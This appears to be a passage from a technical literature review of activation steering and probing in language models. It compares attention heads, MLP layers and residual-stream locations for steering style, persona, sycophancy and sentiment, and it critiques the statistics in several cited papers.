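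Three heads stood out in each model: heads 3, 5 and 28 in layer 20 of Qwen, and heads 24, 30 and 32 in layer 14 of Llama. Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads. They write that the same heads stood out for every trait, but to steer hallucination in Qwen they used heads 8, 9 and 11 in layer 19 instead. Their settings for Llama list both head 0 and head 32, but the layer has only 32 heads, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

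The three heads probably carry whatever manner the system prompt specifies, rather than containing separate mechanisms for malice, enthusiasm and defeatism. Similarly, head 5.10 in GPT-2 Small seems to carry a text's topic, whatever it is.

### Five places to add the direction

The main experiment compared five places within the same layer. For each place, the researchers added the direction under a neutral prompt to bring out a trait, and subtracted it under a trait prompt to suppress the trait. They tried a range of strengths and combined the results into one score. To calculate it, they took the best trait score at each level of coherence and averaged these scores from a coherence of 80 up to the highest level that all five places reached.

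Suppose three steering strengths give trait scores of 30, 60 and 90 at coherence levels of 95, 85 and 70, and the upper limit on coherence is 95. The third result does not count because its coherence is below 80. The best trait score is 60 when the minimum coherence is set between 80 and 85, and 30 when it is set between 85 and 95, so the average over the whole range is 40.

These are the scores for bringing out three of the traits:

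| Where they added the direction | Humour, Qwen | "Loser", Llama | Hallucination, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP layer | 17.8 | 40.4 | 26.4 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 | 45.6 | 56.3 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 | 50.6 | 36.3 |
| Three selected heads | 60.7 | 53.8 | 38.5 |
| Selected heads plus opposing heads | 41.1 | 43.3 | 25.9 |

Six traits and two ways of steering gave 12 conditions per model. The three heads scored best in 11 of them for Qwen and 9 for Llama. Their lead was large for humour but only about three points for "loser". For passion in Qwen, four of the five steering locations scored between 90 and 93 on a stricter version of the measure.

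The exceptions in Llama were eliciting evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Elicited hallucination is hard to score because the judge is also told to penalise made-up facts when rating coherence. For suppressing hallucination in Llama, the heads scored 91, compared with 56 for the whole attention output and 51 for the residual stream after attention.

Which edit has the fewest side effects also depends on the measure. When Izawa and colleagues induced the three harmful traits, adding the direction to the residual stream sometimes reduced MMLU scores and instruction following less than adding it to the attention heads did.

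The choice of steering strengths may have favoured the attention heads. The researchers multiplied each direction by similar factors, starting at 0.5, but the trait rose more gradually when they steered only a few heads. They therefore tested more strengths within the useful range for the heads than for the residual stream.

Suppose that steering either the residual stream or the heads gains 3 points of the trait for every point of coherence lost. If the strengths tested on the stream give coherence levels of 100, 88 and 76, the stream scores 14.4 on the range from 80 to 100. If those tested on the heads give 100, 98, 96 and so on, the heads score 27, although the trade-off is identical. This difference in spacing could explain part of the gap in humour. It is less likely to explain the suppression results, where the heads reached levels that no tested strength reached elsewhere.

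### The same place with different vectors

A head's output is a short vector, which a matrix Oₕ maps into the residual stream. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that adding a fixed vector θₕ to each of several heads is the same as adding one vector to the stream:

x′ + α Σₕ Oₕθₕ

Here x′ is the stream after attention, and α is the steering strength. Four of the five interventions that Izawa and colleagues compared therefore act at the same place. Whether they steered the stream after attention, the whole attention output or a few heads, they added a vector to x′, and only the vector differed. Adding the three heads' combined vector directly to the stream would have produced the same text, so the comparison is not evidence against steering the residual stream.

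The result suggests that the heads supply a better steering vector. The direction measured in the stream after attention combines what the embedding, the earlier layers and this layer's heads contribute, and some of that has little to do with style. For example, the prompts for "evil" ask for harmful suggestions, so the answers differ in content as well as tone. Using only three heads leaves out most of these other differences. Robbani suggested a similar explanation, dilution, for why the heads did better in probing.

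This also helps answer the objection that a narrow edit is cleaner only because it is smaller. If the heads' vector were just a shorter copy of the stream's, a larger α would make up the difference in length, and with enough strengths tested, both vectors would show the same trade-off between trait and coherence. The heads' advantage must therefore come from their vector's direction, except for any part due to the uneven sampling. Comparing their vector with an equally long one from three other heads would have shown whether these particular heads matter.

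Vector length is a bigger problem in another of their experiments, which steered the output of every attention and MLP layer. Only the attention layers they had identified brought out the traits substantially, and MLP layers had little effect. However, they multiplied each component's own difference by 2.5, so a component that normally contributes little also received a small edit. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) avoids this by scaling every direction to a fixed fraction of the residual stream's length. Without such scaling, the weak effect of MLP layers may only mean that their vectors were short.

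The concentration in one layer also seems to depend on the model. In Gemma-3-12B, which has 48 layers, steering the attention output brought out traits in at least six layers between 18 and 28. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLP weights for each token, layers 27, 32 and 39 of 48 were effective, and the best one varied with the trait. Both models had individual heads with a strong effect, but neither had a single layer where all the traits formed. Izawa and colleagues suggest that larger models spread such functions more widely, though these models also differ from the first two in design. In Gemma, steering a whole attention layer did not reduce coherence even at the highest trait scores, so a narrower edit could improve coherence very little.

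### Readable everywhere, controllable at the heads

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* used both probes and steering on attention heads, MLP layers and the residual stream. It studied a kind of sycophancy in which a model answers a question correctly, then switches to a wrong answer when the user says something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?"

In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, probes distinguished sycophantic from non-sycophantic dialogues with an accuracy of 99.6% on the residual stream at layer 15 and 97.3% on MLP outputs around layer 10. Among the heads, only a small group in the middle layers allowed high accuracy. The researchers then used each probe's weights as a steering direction. The table gives the percentage of correct first answers that the models abandoned:

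| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Heads, probe direction | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Heads, random direction | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| MLP output, probe direction | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| MLP output, random direction | 42.6 | 44.7 |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2 | 44.2 |

In Llama, steering the heads halved the rate, while steering MLP outputs along the probe direction worked no better than steering them along a random one. A probe can therefore read an attribute from a component almost perfectly even when its weights are useless for controlling that attribute.

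The result is much weaker for Gemma than for Llama. Most of the reported percentages fit a test set of 164 questions. If the test set is that size, the drop in Gemma is from 35 of 86 answers to 31 of 90, which could easily be chance, while the drop in Llama is from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84.

The wording of the dialogues may explain part of the gap between how accurately probes detect sycophancy and how well steering controls it. In the examples, the sycophantic reply begins "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies", while the other politely disagrees. A probe could therefore be very accurate just by detecting an apology the model has already written, and the direction it learns need not affect whether the model changes its answer.

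The comparison also gave the heads some advantages. The researchers searched for the best number of heads and the best strength, and steered all the chosen heads at once. Steering several MLP layers at once made results worse. With four layers in Llama, the accuracy of first answers fell from 51.8% to 41.5%. But the researchers used the same strength in each layer, so the total change grew with the number of layers.

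Sycophancy depends on the user's earlier objection, and only attention can bring that information to the position where the model is writing. The 32 heads with the best probes attended mostly to the later part of the dialogue, including the user's objection and the model's apology. The style of a reply often depends on earlier text too, so heads are a plausible place to influence both. However, the best heads for sycophancy may not be the best ones for style. Only about a third of them were also among the best 32 for truthfulness, even though truthfulness is closely related to sycophancy. Steering along a truthfulness direction made answers more accurate but did little to stop the model from giving in.

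### Filtering style within each head

In *Dressing Up LLM*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) developed DRESS, a style-steering method that edits only attention heads. They wanted Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat to answer questions in the style of Shakespeare or the 18th-century Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, without changing what the answers say.

The method has three steps:

1. **Choosing heads.** Each question has one answer in the target style and one with the same content in ordinary language, written or rewritten by GPT-4 where necessary. A probe on each head learns to tell the two kinds of answer apart from the activation at the last token. The method keeps the heads with the most accurate probes.
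2. **Filtering directions.** For each of these heads, it subtracts the activation for the ordinary answer from that for the styled one. It keeps only the few directions that account for most of these differences, on the assumption that the rest is noise or content.
3. **Adjusting the strength.** At every token, it increases the edit along directions where the activation falls short of the target style and reduces it where the activation has gone too far.

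Ma and colleagues compared DRESS with other methods, including inference-time intervention (ITI), an earlier technique that also selects heads with probes but adds a single direction to each. Mean-centring uses the average difference without selecting heads. The style score is the percentage of answers that a classifier assigned to the target style, and the content score is the similarity in meaning to the model's unedited answer:

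| Method | Shakespeare: style | Shakespeare: content | *Red Chamber*: style | *Red Chamber*: content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 98.0 | 69.9 | 93.0 | 66.2 |
| Mean-centring | 94.5 | 71.5 | 77.5 | 63.6 |
| ITI | 99.5 | 70.5 | 84.7 | 70.3 |
| DRESS, fixed strength | 99.0 | 71.2 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| DRESS | 99.5 | 73.3 | 97.0 | 70.8 |

One test question was which of "these tourist attractions" is the most visited, with no attractions listed. The unedited model asked for more details. With DRESS, it did the same in mock-Shakespearean English, but with ITI, it named the Great Wall of China and the Colosseum. Both methods use probes to choose which heads to edit, so selecting heads was not enough to keep style separate from content. ITI also preserved content less well as it edited more heads, while DRESS remained stable.

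DRESS cannot show that heads are better than MLP layers for changing style, because Ma and colleagues never edited an MLP layer. They chose heads because earlier work suggested that attention encodes properties of language and that MLP layers do more of the reasoning. Using probes, they also found style-sensitive heads at every depth of the model rather than in a single layer.

Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, found that editing style in well-chosen attention heads can still make a model's answers less truthful. Probes for style and for truthfulness selected some of the same heads, and the two directions overlapped more in these heads than in others. The evidence for this difference is weaker than stated, because the reported t statistic of 2.71 corresponds to a p-value of at least 0.006, not the reported 0.0011.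 The paper's method removes the style directions from the truthfulness directions in the shared heads, so that the model can be steered along each without affecting the other.

### Heads chosen at random

Wang and Veitch tested whether successful steering reveals where a behaviour comes from. As in the original work on ITI, they used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of the first Llama model. Adding the truthfulness direction to these heads made the answers more truthful. Adding it to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, which made the selected heads look special.

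They then replaced the simple directions with trained ones. For a given set of heads, they adjusted the added vectors, and how strongly the model applies them, to make truthful answers more likely and false ones less likely. Doing this on the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training the output matrices of all the heads, but 16 random heads often worked just as well. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of these were each enough, although none of the five had an accurate probe.

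Wang and Veitch suggest that the first comparison was misleading because it used the same activations to choose both the heads and the steering directions. A head with a poor probe also gets a noisy direction, so steering it fails even if a better direction exists.

The trained edits may exploit a route that the model does not otherwise use, as distributed alignment search may, so they do not show that the random heads normally carry information about truthfulness. This possibility is enough to undermine the inference, because a component can control a behaviour without being its source. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) call what steering finds a "control handle". To claim that the model itself uses the direction, they would want further evidence, such as evidence that the direction works on other kinds of text and affects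 little besides the intended concept. The emotion circuits of Wang and colleagues have the same problem.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) makes a similar point about editing stored facts. A successful edit does not show that the edited component is necessary for the behaviour or the best place to edit.

Failure to steer a behavior through a component is also weak evidence that the component is not involved. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studied plus and minus signs in the mathematical answers of five models. In every model, identifiable late layers determined the sign along a single direction, but the success rate of the same intervention there ranged from 4% to 93%. Other components sometimes wrote the same information, and later layers could undo the change. The failure to reduce sycophancy through MLP layers is therefore not enough to show that they play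 no part in it.

### Removing the heads

Izawa and colleagues also ran an ablation, which is better evidence of what the model normally uses. They used system prompts to ask Qwen for each trait, without steering, and set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero at every token. The trait scores dropped sharply, but did not when random heads were removed instead. The results in Llama were similar.

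The ablation answers the objection that later layers merely respond to artificial steering, because the model needed these heads to follow an ordinary prompt. General damage to the model is also an unlikely explanation, since coherence and MMLU scores remained stable and removing the heads in layer 20 of Qwen did not reduce its ability to follow other instructions.

The experiment is weaker evidence that only one layer matters. The researchers removed heads cumulatively, starting with layer 20 and continuing with layers 15 and 19, so the full drop came from removing more than three heads. Removing heads in layers 24 and 18 last made little further difference, but by then less of the trait remained. They did not remove any MLP layers for comparison.

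Since a system prompt described each trait, the heads may be needed mainly to bring that instruction to the tokens of the answer. Other components could still interpret the instruction and produce the humorous or passionate wording. Asking the model to continue a humorous passage, with no instruction to be funny, would test whether it also needs these heads to pick up a style from the text itself.

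## Steering experiments that compare layers

Researchers can add a steering direction at any layer, but whether it works often depends on the layer they choose. They usually choose with a layer sweep, in which they add a direction at one layer at a time and measure how much the output changes. The layer where steering works best is not necessarily the layer where the model encodes the attribute.

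### How a layer sweep works

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used a sweep on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, such as sycophancy. The models answered questions with two options, one of which matched the behaviour. Raj computed a difference in means at every layer and chose a layer in three steps:

1. Add the direction at each layer in turn with a strength of 1 and then −1. Find the layer where the two results differ most.
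2. Take the nine layers centred on that one and try eight strengths between −2 and 2 at each.
3. For each of these layers, add the largest rise in the matching option's probability under positive strengths to the largest fall under negative ones. Choose the layer with the highest total.

Suppose the matching option has an average probability of 0.50 without steering. If the best positive strength at layer 14 raises it to 0.80 and the best negative strength lowers it to 0.35, that layer scores 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45. For a 32-layer model, the procedure takes 64 runs in the first step and 72 in the second.

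Comparing layers fairly is difficult because the length of the residual stream vector changes with depth. A steering vector of length 5 is a quarter as long as a stream vector of length 20, but a twentieth as long as one of length 100. Raj therefore reports the length of each edit relative to that of the stream vector.

The steering vector also differs from layer to layer. If steering fails at layer 10, the later layers may not respond to changes there, or the direction computed at layer 10 may be poor. An ordinary layer sweep does not distinguish between these explanations. Wang and Veitch found the same problem when they compared attention heads.

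### Why researchers usually steer the middle layers

In most layer sweeps for style, steering worked best in the middle layers or somewhat later ones. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) steered a 36-layer model to imitate particular authors. Steering layers 18 to 20 gave the highest style accuracy, 36.0%, and layers 20 to 22 gave 35.0%. Steering all 36 layers gave 2.5%, probably because each edit moved the activation by about a third of its length and the changes accumulated. *DimSteer* (2026) tried six layers of Qwen3.5-4B on four writing prompts. No layer was best for every prompt and style, but layers 18 to 24 gave the most consistent results.

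Steering is usually thought to work less well in early layers because later layers overwrite the edit or because the edit disturbs the processing of individual words, and less well in late layers because too few layers remain to act on it. Researchers have tested only parts of this explanation.

*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compared sentiment steering at different layers of MDLM, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Steering in opposite directions changed the share of positive texts by 74 percentage points at layers 5 to 7, but by 60 points at layers 9 to 11, the last three. Steering was therefore weaker in the layers where probes read sentiment best, which were layers 8 to 11. Later layers may amplify the edit, which would explain the decline with depth, but this is an interpretation rather than a measurement.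 The experiment did not include layers before 5.

*Stories in Space* (2026) provides some evidence of overwriting. Adding a probe's direction for happiness at a single early layer did not change the model's behaviour. Probes at later layers showed the effect disappearing within a few layers, whereas steering a range of layers had an effect that lasted to the output. The paper attributes the disappearance to the model repairing itself. However, an edit stays in the residual stream unless a later component cancels it, so the later probes may have been measuring happiness along different directions.

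Early steering may fail because it disturbs word processing. This is plausible because word identity is easiest to read in early layers, but none of these experiments tested this explanation. Researchers also use correction by later layers to explain opposite results. In Llama-3.3-70B, *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) got better text by steering at layer 33 of 80 than at layer 50, and suggests that the earlier edit gave later layers more opportunity to correct it.

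*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) turned the explanation into a formula and tested it on emotion in models that process several kinds of input, such as text and audio. The formula predicts that steering works best where a probe already reads the emotion well and enough layers remain to act on it. It correctly predicted layer 20 for Qwen2.5-Omni, but it predicted layer 10 for MiniCPM-o-4.5, where the best layer was 19. The researchers had fitted the formula's two thresholds to each model separately, so the correct prediction is weaker evidence than the failed one. Across three models, the best layer for probing ranged from 29% to 100% of the depth, while the best layer for steering stayed between 48% and 74%. The evidence that steering works best in the middle layers is therefore stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

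### Sentiment and the curvature of the steering vector

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, studied why a steering vector often pushes some inputs the wrong way. They measured curvature, or how abruptly the model's prediction responds to small changes in the steering vector. Small changes along "sharp" directions have large effects that vary between inputs, while those along "flat" directions have smaller, more consistent effects.

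Suppose there are two directions, with curvatures of 100 and 1, and the steering vector is (0.2, 1). The sharp direction accounts for only 0.04/1.04, or about 4%, of the vector's squared length. But the curvature along the vector is proportional to

100 × 0.2² + 1 × 1² = 4 + 1 = 5

so the sharp direction accounts for 80% of it. In the real models, the sharp part usually made up 1% to 5% of the squared length.

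To find the best layer for sentiment, they kept only the part of the vector along the flattest directions, rescaled it, and tried to make replies to neutral prompts begin positively:

| Model | Layers tested | Best layer | Inputs pushed the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7, 14 and 21 of 28 | 21 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8, 16 and 24 of 32 | 16 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 8, 15 and 21 of 32 | 15 | 47% |

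These results are weak evidence of where the models encode sentiment. Each "best" layer is the best of only three, and in Llama and Mistral, steering at that layer still failed on about half the inputs. The failure rate is also hard to interpret, because the formula counts an input as pushed the wrong way whenever the steered model gives the negative opening a higher probability than the positive one. It does not subtract the gap between the two before steering, so it can count inputs that steering pushed the right way, but not far enough.

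Experiments with longer texts suggest that the quality of the vector matters more than the layer. When Azizi and colleagues removed only the sharp part of the ordinary vector and had the models write 80 tokens, the sentiment scores were close to the maximum at every layer tested. At layer 13 of Mistral, for example, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1. Some differences between layers in an ordinary sweep may therefore come from a small, erratic part of the vector.

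### Choosing a layer for each input

A sweep normally picks one layer for all inputs, but the best region of layers depends on the concept, according to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026). Testing several concepts at one fixed layer can therefore make steering look less reliable than it is. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) found that the best layer differs greatly even between inputs for the same behaviour.

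The researchers used 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about personality and AI risk, with 1,000 questions each. For every question, they added the difference-in-means vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the log-probability of the matching answer minus that of the other answer. Steerability is the slope of the line that best fits these seven values. For example, if the log-probability difference rises steadily from −1 at a strength of −1 to 2 at a strength of 1, the steerability is 1.5.

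In Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, the best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer. In Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, which has 40, the average distance was 6.5 layers. Choosing the best layer for each question with hindsight raised steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. These gains are upper limits, because the highest of 32 or 40 values can never be lower than the value at a fixed layer.

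To choose a layer without hindsight, Gadgil and colleagues trained a small neural network. They ran a full sweep on 40% of the questions to find the best layer for each. A separate model from OpenAI turned each question into a vector, and the network learned to predict the best layer from it. On new questions, the results were as follows:

| Model | Steerability, fixed layer | Steerability, predicted layer | Gain | Gain with hindsight |
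|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.259 | 1.502 | 19% | 55% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | 1.493 | 1.675 | 12% | 86% |

The differences between inputs are therefore partly predictable, but the network achieved only some of the possible gain. It also raised the share of questions on which steering worked in the intended direction, from 75% to 85% in Llama and from 83% to 85% in Qwen.

Adapting the vector to the input helped more than adapting the layer. A method that computes a new vector for each question but uses one fixed layer raised steerability by 67% in Llama, to 2.098, and by 26% in Qwen, to 1.888. Combining the two methods worked best.

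The researchers use sentiment to motivate their approach. They suggest that praise for a film may involve acting and praise for a restaurant may involve flavour, and that the model may represent these at different layers. They did not test this example. If it holds, there may be no single best layer for steering sentiment, and the result of a layer sweep would depend on the mix of texts.

### Does separability predict the best layer?

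Because sweeps are slow, some researchers choose a layer from the activations alone, often one where the two classes, such as positive and negative texts, are easy to separate. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a variant for emotion in an 80-layer model. It chooses the three layers where probe accuracy rises fastest, and calls the choice of three a heuristic.

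Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, argue that separability is the wrong thing to measure. Their method, TopoSteer, uses pairs of examples in which one matches the target behaviour and the other doesn't. At each layer, it rescales the coordinates to have equal variance and subtracts one activation in each pair from the other. It then treats these differences as points and connects them with the shortest possible network of straight lines between points (a minimum spanning tree). TopoSteer steers at the layer with the longest tree.

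Suppose three pairs have these differences at two layers:

| Layer | Differences | Average | Tree length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1), (2, 0), (2, −1) | (2, 0) | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| B | (2, 3), (2, 0), (2, −3) | (2, 0) | 3 + 3 = 6 |

The steering vector is (2, 0) in both cases, but TopoSteer prefers layer B because the differences are more spread out.

Separability can favour the opposite layer. One common measure is

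D = B / (B + σ²W)

where B is the variation between the classes, W is the variation within them, and σ scales the variation within them. If B and W are both 1, tripling σ from 1 to 3 lowers D from 0.5 to 0.1. It also makes the tree three times as long. The researchers prove that, when only σ changes, the two scores always move in opposite directions.

The theorem shows that the two scores can disagree, but not which one predicts steering better. Apart from an effect of the rescaling, TopoSteer's score does not depend on the average difference, even though that is the vector steering adds. This is because adding the same vector to every difference leaves the tree unchanged.

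The evidence for TopoSteer therefore has to come from experiments. The researchers steered five models towards six personality traits and measured the average probability of the answer that matched the trait. LayerNavigator, one of the methods compared, adds a measure of how consistently the differences point the same way to separability. These are the percentages for steering a single layer:

| Model | No steering | Random layer | Separability | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, directions only |
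|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

Averaged over the models, choosing a layer by separability alone did no better than choosing one at random (76.5% and 76.6%), which supports the criticism of separability. The evidence for TopoSteer's own score is weaker. When the methods chose one, two or three layers to steer at once, the standard version of TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 7 of 15 comparisons, lost in 7 and tied in one.

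The paper reports 10 wins, which matches the version in the last column, where every difference is scaled to length 1 before the tree is built. This more successful version therefore ignores how much the differences vary in length, even though the argument for TopoSteer was that existing scores ignore this variation.

That version also had its largest gains with Qwen-3B. In one case, conscientiousness, it chose the last three layers, 33 to 35, and the matching answer had a probability of 85%, compared with 52% at LayerNavigator's layers 21 to 23. This goes against the preference for middle layers, perhaps because the model only had to give a one-word answer. A late edit has less influence on style that has to persist through a paragraph.

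How well separability predicts the best steering layer may also depend on which tokens it is measured on. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) compared steering results with d′, the distance between the class averages relative to the spread within the classes. The layers with the highest d′ were at or near the best steering layer for most models and behaviours when activations were averaged over the response, but often far from it when only the last token was used. In Qwen, for example, last-token d′ was highest at layers 24 to 30 for three behaviours, but steering worked best at layers 14 to 18. The TopoSteer experiments also used the last token, so they may have tested separability where it predicts worst. Averaging also seems more natural for style and sentiment, which extend over a whole text.

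### Layers that compress their activations

An attribute can be hard to steer at some layers even when a probe detects it accurately. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2026) probed across 25 models and six languages for word inflection, such as whether a noun is plural or a verb is in the past tense. In English, accuracy stayed near 90% to 100% at all depths.

They measured compression by counting the principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) needed to explain a given share of the variance. In GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, this number fell sharply in the middle layers and rose again only at the very end. According to the abstract, steering was less effective in compressed layers, even though probe accuracy remained high.

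Very large values in a few coordinates could explain why probes still work in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the largest activations reached about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 10,000 and 99 others have a variance of 1 each. One component then explains 10,000/10,099, or 99%, of the variance, but a probe can still use the other 99 coordinates. A difference in means could be less reliable, because even a small random difference in the high-variance coordinate might dominate it.

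The link between compression and steering is less certain than Li and Subramani's abstract suggests. The only drop in steering they highlight in the main text is in DeBERTa-v3-Large, about 75% of the way up the layers, yet they list DeBERTa among the models that compress gradually. They also judged steering by whether it changed a probe's prediction, not by the text the model produced.

Inflection belongs to a single word, and the researchers edited the activation at that word. Steering sentiment or style usually means changing activations at many positions over a whole reply, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The large activations are a property of the model rather than of inflection, so they could affect other attributes too. However, compression apparently does not rule out steering, since Izawa and colleagues steered personas at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, which is probably in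 the compressed range.

### The debate over locating and editing facts

An earlier debate about stored facts raised the same question of whether locating information tells researchers where to intervene. In 2023, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters.

The researchers used causal tracing to locate a fact. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and added noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The more the probability recovered, the more information about the fact those layers seemed to carry. They edited the fact with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer.

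The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was near zero at most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the standard choice for ROME. It should have been positive if facts are easiest to change where the model stores them. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

These two percentages partly reflect how well ROME works. On average, edits achieved more than 96% of the possible change at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But in the researchers' tests of other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

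They suggested that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This would explain why editing can succeed at a layer that normally plays no part in recalling the fact. They concluded only that causal tracing and editing are suited to different questions, not that causal tracing is useless.

Later work mostly extended the criticism, including the 2025 experiments on random attention heads and the 2026 study of plus and minus signs, both described in the previous section. However, Wang and Veitch found that heads chosen with probes were still slightly better than random ones at changing the probabilities of fixed multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have detected something relevant about those heads.

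### What the best steering layer reveals

The best layer for steering need not be one that writes the attribute, because the residual stream accumulates the outputs of earlier layers. If layers 8, 12 and 16 each write part of a formal style, steering may work best at layer 17, where the residual stream contains all three parts.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found a similar pattern for personas. It measured how much each layer adds to the effect of a prompt that asks for a trait, then checked where the layers that earlier researchers had chosen for steering fell in this pattern. In 8 of 9 combinations of model and trait, the chosen layer was the last one that added a large amount, or the layer immediately after it. The best steering layer may therefore show roughly by which layer a model has finished writing an attribute into the residual stream, at least when a prompt asks for it.

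Comparing layers by steering gives much weaker evidence of where the model computes an attribute than of where steering works best in that experiment, because the vector, the input and the length of the answer can all change which layer comes out best. To find the layers that produce a formal style, researchers would need to remove the outputs of individual layers while the model writes formally without steering, and check which removals make the text less formal.

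## Evidence from conflicts between context and stored knowledge

Suppose a prompt reads "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" A model that has learned that the capital is Paris can answer from the prompt ("Rome") or from memory ("Paris"). Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, one of several studies of such knowledge conflicts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists two related kinds of conflict, one between passages in the same prompt and the other within what a model learned in training.

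Researchers have probed attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream for conflicts between the prompt and the model's stored knowledge, as Tak and colleagues did for emotion. This makes the experiments useful here, although a conflict is not a text attribute. Conflicts also make it easier to distinguish whether a signal is present from whether the model uses it. When a model classifies a review correctly, its answer matches the review's sentiment, so a probe could be detecting either. In a conflict, whether the prompt contradicts the model's memory and which answer the model gives are separate labels.

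### The conflict signal at three places

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, studied Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. To find the model's memorised answer to each question, they first asked it the question without any supporting text. They then paired the question with a passage that supported either this answer or a different one. At every layer, they trained logistic regressions on activations from the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. They took these activations at the last token, before the model had written anything. No question appeared in both the training and the test set.

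In the early layers, accuracy was no better than guessing. It began to rise around layer 8 and peaked at layer 14 in all three places, where the best accuracy was about 90%. After that, accuracy on the residual stream declined only slightly, while accuracy on the attention and MLP outputs fell well below it. Llama-2-7B showed the same pattern.

This is what one would expect if the components write the conflict signal in the middle layers and then stop, while the stream keeps what they wrote. Suppose, for simplicity, that each layer has one component. Those in layers 9 to 14 each add 0.5 along some direction if there is a conflict and −0.5 if there is none. Every component in the model also adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Classifying prompts by the sign of the result then gives these accuracies:

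| Layer | Signal in the component's output | Accuracy on that output | Signal in the stream | Noise in the stream | Accuracy on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | ±0.5 | 84% | ±2 | 1.73 | 88% |
| 14 | ±0.5 | 84% | ±3 | 1.87 | 95% |
| 20 | 0 | 50% | ±3 | 2.24 | 91% |
| 32 | 0 | 50% | ±3 | 2.83 | 86% |

The residual stream still contains the whole signal at layer 32, although no component has added to that signal for 18 layers, and dilution lowers the accuracy only slowly.

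In a real model, probe accuracy on later components could stay above 50%, because these components read the stream and may pass on part of what it contains. A low score on a component's output is therefore more informative than a high one. For emotion, Maheswaran and Desarkar found almost no difference between the three places, even in the last block, so their probes don't show where components stop writing the signal. The fall in the conflict experiment is better evidence, though a linear probe would also miss a signal that later components write in a nonlinear form.

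The main dataset, NQSwap, creates conflicts by replacing a name in a passage and leaving the surrounding text unchanged. The probes may therefore have detected names that don't fit their passages, rather than conflicts with answers the model remembers.

### Which answer the model will give

Zhao and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the model would answer from memory or from the passage, using only prompts where the two conflicted. These probes improved until layer 16 or 17, two or three layers after the conflict signal peaked. The researchers conclude that the model first detects the conflict and then selects a source. That order is plausible, but the gap between the peaks is weak evidence for it, particularly since the two kinds of probe were trained on different sets of prompts.

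Also, between layers 20 and 30, a few coordinates of the residual stream accounted for more of its total size when the model was about to answer from the passage rather than from stored knowledge. The attention and MLP outputs showed no clear pattern of this kind.

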